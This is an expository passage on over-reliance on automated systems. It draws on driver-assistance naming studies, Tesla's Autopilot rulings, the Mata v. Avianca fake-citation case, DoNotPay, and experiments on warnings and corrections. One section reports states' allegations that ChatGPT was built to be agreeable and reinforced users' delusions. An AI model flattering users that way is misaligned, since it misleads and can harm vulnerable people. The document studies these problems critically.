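Carmakers use names ranging from "Driving Assistant Plus" to "Autopilot" for driver-assistance systems that do much the same job. Researchers can put people in identical cars, describe the system to them differently, and film what they do with their hands. Court cases involve higher stakes than most experiments, but judges often have to decide whether a claim was misleading rather than whether it changed anyone's behaviour.

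Most of the systems discussed here are at Level 2 on the driving automation scale published by SAE International, an engineering organisation. A Level 2 system can control the car's speed and keep it in its lane, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time and be ready to take over without notice.

### What drivers think the names allow

In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers by telephone. Each driver heard two of five Level 2 system names, chosen at random, and said which activities would be safe while the system was on (Teoh, 2020, *What's in a name?*). The interviewers did not mention the carmakers or explain what the systems did.

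More people thought each activity was safe when they were asked about "Autopilot", Tesla's name, than when they were asked about the other four names. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of those asked about Autopilot thought they could safely take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the others. Six percent thought they could safely take a nap, compared with 3% for the other names. Answers varied less among the other four, even though one of them, Nissan's "ProPilot Assist", also contains "pilot".

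Because the names were assigned at random, they must have caused the difference in answers. But people associate a name with more than its literal meaning. Many respondents had presumably heard of Tesla's Autopilot before the interviewer called, so some of the 48% may reflect Tesla's reputation or press coverage.

Believing that hands-free driving is safe is less of a mistake with Cadillac's Super Cruise than with the other four systems. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and uses a camera to check that they are looking ahead, while the others warn drivers who let go. Yet no more than a third of people thought hands-free driving would be safe with Super Cruise. Some of the rest were underestimating the system, so a modest name can also mislead people.

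The survey measured only beliefs, and few respondents had driven a car with a Level 2 system, so it can't show what Tesla owners do after a month of commuting.

### One car with two names

*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) studied how people drove as well as what they believed. The researchers recruited 90 people around Washington, DC, who had never driven a car with a Level 2 system, for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American charity. Everyone drove the same Cadillac with Super Cruise, but the researchers covered the logos and told half of the participants that the system was called "DriveAssist" and the other half "AutonoDrive".

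Each name came with its own briefing, given as a booklet, a video or an on-road demonstration. The DriveAssist briefing emphasised the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, while the AutonoDrive briefing emphasised what the system could do. The AutonoDrive booklet and video showed a smiling driver with her hands behind her head, and the video's narrator sounded energetic until he reached the limits, which he read quickly and flatly. Both briefings included all the important safety information and contained nothing false, so the comparison resembles a choice that makers face when they write an accurate launch announcement.

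Participants filled in one questionnaire after the briefing and another after driving about 31 miles on a freeway with a researcher beside them. All but two of the 90 understood from the briefing that they had to keep paying attention to the road. But the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the system would avoid a collision in each of the eight situations the researchers described, such as a deer walking towards the lane. Super Cruise is not designed to avoid collisions and would probably have failed in most of these situations. The AutonoDrive group also said they were more willing to eat or hold a phone to their ear while the system was on.

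After the drive, the groups differed significantly on only three of the eight situations. The gap had narrowed because the DriveAssist group had become more confident about five of the situations, while the AutonoDrive group's answers hadn't changed significantly. On a separate question, the share of the DriveAssist group who wrongly thought the car would slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62%.

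The Bayesian example above predicts this result when people don't notice a system's errors. Drivers had little chance to see the system fail during half an hour on a quiet road in dry weather, so both groups took an uneventful trip as evidence that the system could do more than it can.

The table separates what people believed after the drive from what they did during it. The researchers measured hand and foot positions in four two-minute stretches of video.

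| | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| **Beliefs after the drive** | | |
| Knew that the system does not respond to cars at the sides | 84% | 44% |
| Knew that it does not respond to cars behind | 89% | 69% |
| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it is | 11% | 42% |
| **Observed driving** | | |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel, first stretch | 61% | 81% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel, all four stretches | 77% | 88% |
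| Time with feet away from the pedals, all four stretches | 54% | 70% |
| Took more than five seconds to retake the wheel | 6% | 23% |

The AutonoDrive group clearly relied on the system more, but not necessarily too much. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals as long as they watch the road, so the drivers who kept their hands close to the wheel were being more careful than the system required.

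The last row is closer to a measure of over-reliance. Near the end of the eastbound route, the system handed control back with a beep and a flashing light, but no advance notice. The researchers set four seconds as the longest acceptable response time, and the groups did not differ significantly by that standard (p = 0.22). This test was weak because the researcher in the passenger seat often told slow drivers to take the wheel. Some drivers may also have waited because they expected an expert to speak up if something was wrong.

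The name and the briefing changed together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the name. It does show that people can recognize that a name is exaggerated and still be misled. Many people in the AutonoDrive group thought the name oversold the system, but the group as a whole still overestimated what it could do.

### What happens when drivers see the limits

Singer and Jenness also describe an experiment that comes closer to the long-term test missing from chatbot research. Beggiato and Krems gave each of 51 people one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. One description was accurate, one left out potential problems, and one added problems that didn't exist. Participants then drove a simulator three times over six weeks.

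People's beliefs about the system became more accurate with experience, whichever description they had read. Trust mostly rose among those who had read the accurate or overly negative description. It fell among those who had read the flattering one, and they ended with the lowest trust of the three groups. This supports the contrast theory, which holds that a flattering introduction lowers trust once people discover the system's faults. The description still affected trust after much of its effect on beliefs had faded, but the effect on trust had reversed.

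The effect of an accurate introduction can also fade. In a later study by Beggiato and others, 15 people drove a real car with adaptive cruise control ten times over two months. Their trust settled after about five drives, or three and a half hours. They tended to forget limits they had learned about in training but never encountered on the road.

The strongest evidence that an introduction can cause dangerous over-reliance comes from a German simulator experiment by Körber, Baseler and Bengler. They gave people introductory material that either promoted or lowered trust in a Level 3 system, which lets drivers look away from the road until it asks them to take over. People who received the trust-promoting material spent more time looking away, responded more slowly in an emergency and were more likely to crash. The effect on crashes matters more than an effect on where people put their hands,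 though people may take risks in a simulator that they wouldn't take on a road.

### Tesla and "Autopilot"

In November 2023 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of advertising its cars as if they could drive themselves. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a claim that the system was designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025, concluded that the marketing was misleading, and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California.

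In December 2025 the California DMV accepted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, so it kept both licences (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

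Tesla has since sued to overturn the finding. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla argues the department never proved consumers were confused about whether the cars were safe to drive without a human at the wheel. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla in the article, replies that a poll by Tesla's own expert found about a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names. Even if that figure is right, a confused buyer may still become a careful driver after reading the manual or feeling the car drift towards a barrier.

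Some drivers have relied on Autopilot too much. IIHS describes three fatal crashes between 2016 and 2019 in which Autopilot was on and the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel. Tesla calls Autopilot's steering a "hands-on feature" in its manual. After investigating one fatal crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board cited over-reliance as a factor, and a board member worried that the name Autopilot could lead drivers to think they needn't pay attention.

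Such over-reliance may come from the system's name, but it may also come from experience. A driver who has let go of the wheel a hundred times without incident has a reason to do it again, whatever the system is called. In the AAA experiment, drivers became more confident after a single uneventful trip, even when the briefing had emphasised the system's limits.

Comparing how drivers behaved before and after Tesla changed the name might not separate these explanations, because other things changed too. Electrek reports that Tesla stopped selling Autopilot as a separate product in the US and Canada in January 2026 and began to offer Full Self-Driving only by subscription. Any change in behaviour could come from the new products or from the different people who pay for them.

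### A lawyer and a "super search engine"

The best-known case of over-reliance on a chatbot is *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata was suing the airline Avianca over a personal injury, and in 2023 his lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. When Avianca's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, the judge asked for copies, and Mata's lawyers submitted made-up opinions.

In the *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel wrote that there was "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool, but that lawyers are responsible for the accuracy of what they file. According to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*, he especially criticized the lawyers for standing by the cases after others had questioned them.

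Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who had used ChatGPT, had practised for 30 years. He testified that he thought it was "a super search engine" and had not realised it could invent cases. "My reaction was, ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere," he said. He also had a practical reason to try something new, because his firm had no account with Westlaw or LexisNexis, the main legal databases, and had only limited access to federal cases through a third service.

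OpenAI's framing does not explain this mistake well. The company had introduced ChatGPT as a "research preview", not a search engine, and the first limitation it listed was that answers could sound plausible and be wrong. Schwartz said he had heard about ChatGPT from his children and from articles. He seems to have guessed how it worked by comparing it with the research tools he knew, as people do when they form folk theories of other systems.

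The theory also helped Schwartz explain away a warning sign. According to Inner City Press's notes from the hearing, he admitted that he looked for one of the cases, *Varghese*, couldn't find it, and cited it anyway, saying he thought there were cases that Google couldn't find. That is a natural assumption for someone who believes a search engine retrieved the case, but someone who knows that a chatbot composes its answers would be much more likely to suspect that the case doesn't exist.

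Schwartz's account may not be fully reliable, because a misunderstanding would look better to the court than carelessness. Legal Dive reports that Castel called Schwartz's separate claim that ChatGPT had merely supplemented his research untruthful. But the search-engine explanation is plausible, since user studies have found the same confusion among people who weren't defending themselves in court.

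OpenAI may still bear some responsibility, because a prominent statement that ChatGPT does not look up cases might have prevented the error, even if nothing the company wrote caused it. The chatbot's behaviour probably mattered more than what OpenAI wrote or left out, because it produced convincing case names, citations and quotations in the form a lawyer expects from a real database. On the available evidence, Schwartz's own theory made the mistake possible, and it reached the court because he did not check the output.

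### More than 2,000 later cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, mostly fake citations. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026). An earlier version of Charlotin's page listed 1,352 cases.

The total doesn't show how often people make this mistake. It leaves out invented citations that no court has noticed or ruled on, so the real number is higher. Charlotin also includes some cases in which someone alleged AI use but the court did not confirm it. The growth is also hard to interpret, because more people now use AI to write legal documents and judges have learned to look for fake citations. The share of AI-assisted filings that contain fake citations could have fallen while the total rose.

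The database shows that publicity has not stopped the problem. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) recalls expecting the story of the first fake citations to "inoculate" many lawyers against the same mistake, an assumption he calls naive. But nobody can count the lawyers who read about Schwartz and then checked their citations, because no database records them.

Later offenders are also less likely to have Schwartz's excuse of believing that chatbots couldn't invent cases, since by 2026 invented cases had been in the news for several years. Some probably knew the risk but were in a hurry, or had stopped checking citations after finding so many correct ones. In such cases, neither the maker's framing nor a mistaken belief about chatbots explains the error very well.

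### The "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay, an American subscription service, provides a very clear example of oracle-like framing. It advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and promised "ironclad" demand letters, according to the Federal Register's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024).

In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged that DoNotPay's "AI lawyer" was not an adequate substitute for a human lawyer. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

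The order required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. It also bars the company from claiming that its service can replace a professional unless it has evidence. The FTC rejected a suggestion to also require disclaimers about inaccurate advice, replying that the ban on unsupported claims was designed to stop the company from overstating what its service could do.

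The order addresses claims that DoNotPay made without enough evidence. To call advertising deceptive, the FTC generally has to show that it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them, not that it changed what any particular customer did. The case therefore provides no estimate of how many people skipped a human lawyer because of the term "robot lawyer", or how many would have done so anyway because they couldn't afford one. Without DoNotPay, someone contesting a parking ticket may realistically have had no help.

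### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in state court. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not.

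According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that it then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused it of "pretending to be their fake friend". Florida's attorney general had made a similar complaint in June, alleging that OpenAI had falsely assured users that its product was safe. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

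OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It points to parental controls, break reminders and ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features it introduced in August 2026. The company also says that no system can be perfect and that it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

Only part of the states' case concerns launch framing, such as public assurances that ChatGPT is safe. Another part concerns the chatbot's behaviour, such as agreeable replies to deluded users. Bird's phrase "fake friend" could refer to either. Proving that the replies caused harm would not show that the assurances did.

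The assurance could still have had an effect that the trust experiments don't measure. A parent who reads that a chatbot is safe may let a child use it alone, even if the child never sees the claim. The framing would then influence who uses the chatbot and how closely they are supervised, and what happens after that would depend on the conversation. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to know how many parents would have decided differently after reading a more cautious description.

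### From a misleading claim to changed behaviour

Tesla customers in California faced a similar problem when they sued over a claim on Tesla's website that cars sold since October 2016 had the hardware needed for full self-driving. A trial judge let thousands of buyers sue together because they had probably been exposed to the claim. A federal appeals court reversed this decision on 16 October 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The judges said the plaintiffs couldn't show that all the buyers had seen the claim. The court did not rule on whether the claim was false, and the case continues.

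A misleading claim has an effect only if it reaches people and makes them do something they wouldn't otherwise have done. Figures from the IIHS survey can illustrate how much these two steps matter. Suppose 48% of drivers who know a system as "Autopilot" take their hands off the wheel, 33% would do so under another name, and the name never makes anyone more cautious. If all drivers know the name, it accounts for 15 of every 48 drivers who let go, or 31%. If only half know it, 40.5% of all drivers let go, and the name accounts for 7.5 of those 40.5 percentage points, or about 19%.

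These numbers are only an illustration, because they assume that people drive the way they answered a telephone survey. The respondents were also not Tesla owners, who can learn from a manual, a warning system and their own experience, any of which could make the real effect of the name smaller. The effect could also be larger, since the people who buy a Tesla may be the ones who find the name most persuasive.

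The example helps explain why a regulator and a court can reasonably reach different conclusions about the same words. Even if every driver knows the name, one who lets go of the wheel would probably have done so anyway, so it would be hard to prove that the name caused any particular crash. But among a million drivers who know the name, 150,000 would let go because of it. A regulator who wants to prevent crashes has good reason to act on that figure without knowing who those drivers are.

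Companies are in the best position to measure how much their current wording changes what people do. A chatbot maker could show its usual welcome text to a random half of new users and a plainer one to the rest, then compare how often each group opens the sources behind an answer. A carmaker could do the same with the text that introduces its driver-assistance system and use the car's sensors to measure how long drivers look away from the road. Neither company would have to make a false claim.

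## Can warnings, tutorials and interface changes correct a misleading first impression?

People who read a misleading introduction may still believe it after the maker rewrites it. Many Tesla owners, for example, presumably still think of their cars as having "Autopilot". A maker can try to correct such beliefs before people next use the product, while they are reading an answer, or after a mistake. Researchers have tested many of these remedies, but nearly always as ways to reduce over-reliance in general. In the trials described below, researchers never first misled people about an assistant and then tried to undo the effect.

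A remedy can reduce over-reliance simply by making people reject more of everything. To allow for this, we can rearrange the formula used earlier for expert labels and roughly estimate how many of an assistant's mistakes people spot:

share of mistakes spotted = 1 − over-reliance ÷ (1 − under-reliance)

Someone who accepts 60% of an assistant's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones isn't telling them apart. If they still accept 60% of the right answers but only 30% of the wrong ones, they have spotted about half the mistakes they would otherwise have accepted. A good remedy raises this share without making people reject many more right answers.

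### Stating how accurate a system is

The most direct correction is to tell people how often a system is right. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett tried this in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (2019) with an email tool that highlighted sentences it classified as meeting requests. People expected such a tool to be right about 75% of the time, so the researchers built one that was right only 50% of the time.

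In the first of two experiments, 116 people tried the tool on four emails. Some then saw a dial showing that it was 50% accurate. Others saw four example sentences with the tool's decision on each, including one arguably wrong decision. Afterwards, people who had seen the dial estimated the tool's accuracy at about 68%, compared with 79% among those who had not. The dial therefore reduced the overestimate by only a little over a third.

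In the second experiment, 325 people used the tool on 20 emails. One version's mistakes were mostly highlights on sentences that weren't requests, and the other's were mostly missed requests. Both versions were right half the time, but people estimated that the first was 71% accurate and the second 58%. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest this is because ignoring a false highlight is easier than arranging a meeting by hand when the tool misses a request. Using the tool therefore did not fully correct people's estimates either, because they seem to have judged it partly by how much trouble its mistakes caused.

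Preparing people for mistakes made them more satisfied with the version that missed requests, and more willing to use it. This gives makers a commercial reason to be modest about what their tools can do, but the researchers did not measure over-reliance or under-reliance. They also corrected expectations that people already had, not a claim that someone had made about the tool.

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) found in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* that people's trust in a model depended on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed in practice, and that the observed accuracy could change the effect of the stated one. A stated accuracy is similar to a product claim, so an inflated claim may lose influence once users can see how well the system does.

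### Lessons on how chatbots work

Unlike a percentage, a lesson can explain why a chatbot makes mistakes. In October 2024, Puppart and Aru gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight maths puzzles, each with a suggested answer from ChatGPT (*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, 2025). Half the suggestions were wrong. Before the puzzles, all the students read a brief introduction to ChatGPT. About half also read about how it generates text, what its limitations are and how to use it sensibly, which took them about three and a half minutes longer.

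The students who read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 36.8% of the right suggestions, compared with 19.1%, a significant difference. They spotted about 23% of the mistakes by the formula above, compared with about 31% in the other group. The groups were too small for precise estimates, but there is no sign that the lesson helped students tell right answers from wrong ones.

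The text probably gave students a reason to doubt every answer without helping them with any particular puzzle. They still had to solve the puzzle themselves to find out whether a suggestion was wrong. The students who read about ChatGPT's limitations did not even feel significantly better informed about them than the other students.

Other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a five-minute text by Morrill and Noetel that reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. They also cite one by Chiang and Yin that reduced over-reliance by warning people that a system did worse on unfamiliar data. This warning may have helped because it described a particular weakness.

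Longer lessons with practice look more promising. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils learned how language models work and fail, then practised judging answers and improving their requests. Two days later, 76 of them and 40 pupils who had not attended worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested request. Half of these requests left out important information, so the chatbot tended to give an incomplete answer.

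Pupils who had attended the workshop used the poor requests less often than other pupils (51.5% against 66.7%), but used the good ones almost as often (74.4% against 79.2%). After using a poor request, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the other group. They also distinguished more sharply between the answers to good and poor requests when judging whether an answer was correct. They seem to have become more selective, not just more suspicious. Their final scores were also modestly higher.

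School timetables determined which classes took the workshop, so the groups may have differed from the start. Of the pupils who took the workshop, 27 missed the test. An incomplete answer is probably easier to notice than an invented fact, and Clerc and colleagues neither taught pupils to check facts against other sources nor tested whether they did.

Even experts with much more training can be misled by mistakes in fluent text. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about six fictitious patients. Physicians who were given advice with planted errors scored significantly lower for diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free advice. Since all 44 had taken the course, the trial doesn't show how they would have done without it.

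### Practice at finding mistakes

Researchers can let people find a system's weaknesses themselves instead of describing them. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Between two sets of ten reviews, most participants did a debugging exercise. They looked at eight of the AI's decisions, marked the ones they thought were wrong, corrected the words it had highlighted as evidence, and then found out how well they had done.

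The exercise reduced the share of reviews people judged correctly from 67% to 63%. Afterwards, when the AI was right and they had initially disagreed with it, they switched to its answer 30% of the time, down from 38%. They resisted wrong advice 61% of the time, compared with 64% before. The fall in accuracy was statistically significant, but most of the changes in reliance were not.

These people seem not to have needed the exercise, because they already underestimated the AI. On average, they thought it was right on fewer than six reviews in ten, when it was right on eight. The researchers then showed them a set of the AI's decisions, half of which were wrong. People who saw its worst decisions first had the largest fall in following correct advice, from 43% to 29%, although the order made no significant difference overall. A demonstration can mislead people by showing far more mistakes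 than they will meet in ordinary use, just as it can by showing too few.

Simply urging people to be sceptical has also had disappointing results. In an experiment by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, reported by the German research programme TRR 318, people classified images with advice from an AI that became worse over time. Calls for scepticism did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it, even though people had growing reason to distrust the AI.

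### Warnings beside an answer

The most familiar remedy that people see while using an AI assistant is the notice in ChatGPT's interface. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested it with 186 medical students in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. Each student chose between two diagnoses for each of three fictitious patients, then read an explanation, supposedly from ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct. Half of the students also saw a prominent notice that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% of the time without it.

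The paper's title is a little too strong. These students ignored most of the advice, so there was little reliance for the notice to reduce. The estimate was also imprecise, since the notice could have halved the odds of changing a diagnosis or more than doubled them. Because the researchers had written each case to fit both diagnoses, switching was not clearly a mistake. The trial shows that the notice has little effect on people who are already sceptical, but it doesn't show what happens when people trust ChatGPT.

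People's own accounts of whether a warning influenced them are weak evidence of its effect. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short passages of advice and say, on a scale of 1 to 5, how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The average influence rating was 3.40 for a disclaimer in bold type and 3.12 for passages with no disclaimer. Some participants took a disclaimer on AI content as a sign of honesty, and one said it had increased their confidence. If many people react this way, a warning could strengthen the effect of a flattering introduction. However, the survey was small, and where the disclaimers appeared made no significant difference.

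Warnings within chatbots' answers have become rare. EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* describes a study of how chatbots from OpenAI, Google and about a dozen other developers responded to 500 health questions. Only about 1% of the outputs from 2025 stated that the chatbot wasn't qualified to give medical advice, and simply advising people to see a doctor did not count as such a statement.

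The best direct comparison of several remedies is *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). The researchers gave 400 Americans two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People answered by themselves, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. The advice was as likely to be wrong as right. One group saw plain advice. Another saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, because the chatbot might lack information about their situation. A third saw it with the words GPT-4o generated with the least confidence highlighted in red or pink. The last group saw an argument for one of the answers but wasn't told which one.

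The table covers cases in which people had initially disagreed with the advice. The last column uses the formula above.

| Form of advice | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Mistakes spotted (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% | 15% |
| With a reminder to verify | 44% | 29% | 38% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% | 27% |
| Answer implied | 37% | 42% | 36% |

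All three remedies appear to have reduced over-reliance, but only the reminder did so without making people reject correct advice more often. It was also the only one to significantly improve the balance between following correct and incorrect advice (p = 0.04). This is modest evidence, because the researchers made many comparisons and none of the remedies significantly raised the share of correct final answers. In a second task, estimating how many beans were in a jar, no remedy significantly improved this balance.

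The reminder may have worked better than the notice in Kıyak and colleagues' trial because people started out relying on the advice much more. The reminder was also longer and gave a reason to check. But participants saw it only a few times in about ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that appears under every answer, as ChatGPT's does.

More detail isn't necessarily better. People who saw the highlighting found the advice less accurate and less helpful than people who saw it without highlighting, and they rejected nearly half of the correct advice. The highlighting reflected GPT-4o's uncertainty about words, which is different from uncertainty about facts. A model may give similar probabilities to two ways of phrasing something true, or a high probability to words that state something false.

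Uncertain wording is easier to understand. In an experiment by Kim and others, a search engine began some medical answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". People agreed with it less often and got more answers right. Such wording is useful only if the assistant tends to use it when it is wrong. If it hedged every answer, the hedge would be no more informative than a standing disclaimer.

### Sources, explanations and deciding first

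Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of how people respond to AI mistakes. They conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. Citing sources did more to reduce reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. This makes sense because a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete. But a source helps only if people open it, and the lawyers who cited invented cases had been given references that looked valid.

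Descriptions of where a system tends to fail also look promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study by Cabrera and others in which such descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on an AI more appropriately in three areas. A maker could put similar descriptions on a welcome screen. A lawyer would know what to check after reading "often invents legal citations", but not after reading "can make mistakes". But the maker has to keep the list up to date, or a warning about an old model will make people reject good answers from a new one.

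Asking people to decide before they see an answer forces them to think about the question. Buçinca and others found that this and similar obstacles, which they call cognitive forcing, can reduce over-reliance. They do not eliminate it, however. Everyone in the experiment by Bo and colleagues had to answer first, and people who saw plain advice still followed more than half of the wrong advice they had disagreed with. Deciding first also takes time, and someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a long report would lose most of the benefit if they had to summarise it themselves first.

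Giving people a stronger reason to be careful may not be enough either. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that was usually wrong on the questions people were asked. Paying for correct answers raised AI users' accuracy from 9% to 16%, but people without the AI got 27% right. Some participants who would have answered correctly on their own asked the AI and ended up wrong. The size of this effect doesn't carry over to chatbots that are usually right.

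### Making a system easier to predict

Makers can also change the product to help people work out for themselves what it does. In *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, a study of folk theories by Eslami and colleagues, Facebook users saw versions of their feed with "seams", visible hints about how the algorithm had filtered it. The hints helped them develop theories quickly, but the researchers did not test whether those theories were accurate, and a theory formed quickly can still be wrong.

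Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) did test accuracy in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*. They showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ordered by one of 25 algorithms, without any explanation, then asked them to predict which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. The researchers expected people to succeed only if the algorithm used an idea they would readily think of, combined everything into a single idea, and applied that idea as they would.

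People predicted an algorithm's behaviour best when it met all three conditions, even if a large language model did the ranking. When the algorithm failed any of them, people did little better than guessing, even if it only counted certain words. Complexity therefore mattered less than whether the algorithm's behaviour matched an idea people already had.

A general-purpose chatbot's mistakes are very hard to predict. It may explain a difficult theorem correctly and then get a simple comparison of two decimals wrong, and no everyday idea explains both results. A maker can still make some of the behaviour predictable. For instance, an assistant could always mark which statements it took from a web page and which it generated without looking anything up. Many people confuse generating text with searching for it, and this label would correct them when the confusion matters. It wouldn't show whether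 the page was right, though, and nobody appears to have tested whether such labels undo the effect of presenting an assistant as an expert.

### Apologies, explanations and retractions

An assistant can apologise after a mistake, but an apology gives users no information about which of its next answers will be right. An apology that restores trust in an unreliable assistant could increase over-reliance. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) quotes one user who found it "a bit suspicious when the chatbot starts apologizing" and concedes without proper reasoning. Kahr and colleagues found that trust often recovers without any apology, so a fair test would need a group that sees the same mistake and later answers but no apology.

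An explanation of a mistake can be more useful if it helps people predict the next one. "I'm sorry, I got that wrong" could follow any mistake, but if the assistant says it didn't search for the case it cited, the user has reason to look up the other cases too. However, the explanation can itself be false, like anything else a chatbot generates about itself.

Even a true correction may not remove the effect of what people first believed, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. They first read that a closet contained paint and gas cylinders, then later read a correction that it had been empty. Many remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain details such as the thick smoke. Corrections worked better when they also supplied another cause,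 such as arson.

One explanation is that people would rather keep a discredited account than have none. Someone who attributes a chatbot's good answers to its being an "expert" may have the same difficulty if the maker only withdraws that word, because they still need a way to explain why the answers sound so knowledgeable. A better correction would give them another explanation, such as that the chatbot composes plausible text and can do so whether or not it has the facts. The machine video in Chen and colleagues' experiment gave people such an explanation, but it did not make them more accurate.

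Advertising claims can also survive a correction. In the late 1970s the FTC made Listerine's manufacturer spend about $10 million on advertisements admitting that the mouthwash did not prevent colds or sore throats. Fewer people believed the claim afterwards, but many Listerine users still did. Mouthwash is a fairly close comparison for a chatbot that gives advice people can't check, because colds go away by themselves and users may credit the mouthwash.

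The comparison is weaker for tasks with quick feedback, because a programmer can see whether a chatbot's code runs, while readers of the warehouse story had only the reports as evidence. But even accurate beliefs may not restore trust, as Beggiato and Krems's adaptive cruise control experiment showed.

Making people generally more sceptical may not correct a particular false belief. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study by Spearing and others in which countermeasures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI, but did not reduce the influence of specific misinformation the AI had produced. If the same is true of product claims, a warning that "AI can make mistakes" will not correct the belief that "this AI is an expert", because people can easily believe both.

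A correction must also reach the people who need it. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information, and the tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* held the airline responsible, although the airline pointed out that the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The order that made DoNotPay notify its past subscribers is a better model for reaching the people affected.

Researchers could test a retraction with three groups. One would read that an assistant performs at expert level, another would read the same claim and then a retraction, and the third would never see the claim. All three would then judge the same mixture of right and wrong answers. If people who read the retraction still accepted more wrong answers than those who never saw the claim, the difference would measure the claim's continued influence. Giving some people an alternative explanation along with the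 retraction would show whether the explanation helps, as it did in the warehouse fire study.

### Checking without distrust

Pyae proposes that makers stop trying to adjust how much people trust a chatbot and instead make checking a routine, much as a careful writer proofreads without assuming the text is bad. This could work better than a warning, according to the formula. In the earlier example about humour, more caution cut over-reliance from 54% to 42% but raised under-reliance from 10% to 30%. If routine checking raised the share of mistakes people spot from 40% to 80%, over-reliance would fall to 18% and under-reliance would stay at 10%.

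The evidence for the proposal comes from a survey of 153 chatbot users, most of them students who used a chatbot every day. About 67% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it, and 37% that they generally trust the answers. There was almost no correlation between trusting and checking (r = 0.01). One user wrote, "I usually trust chatbot response when I provide all necessary data to it", but added that they always check.

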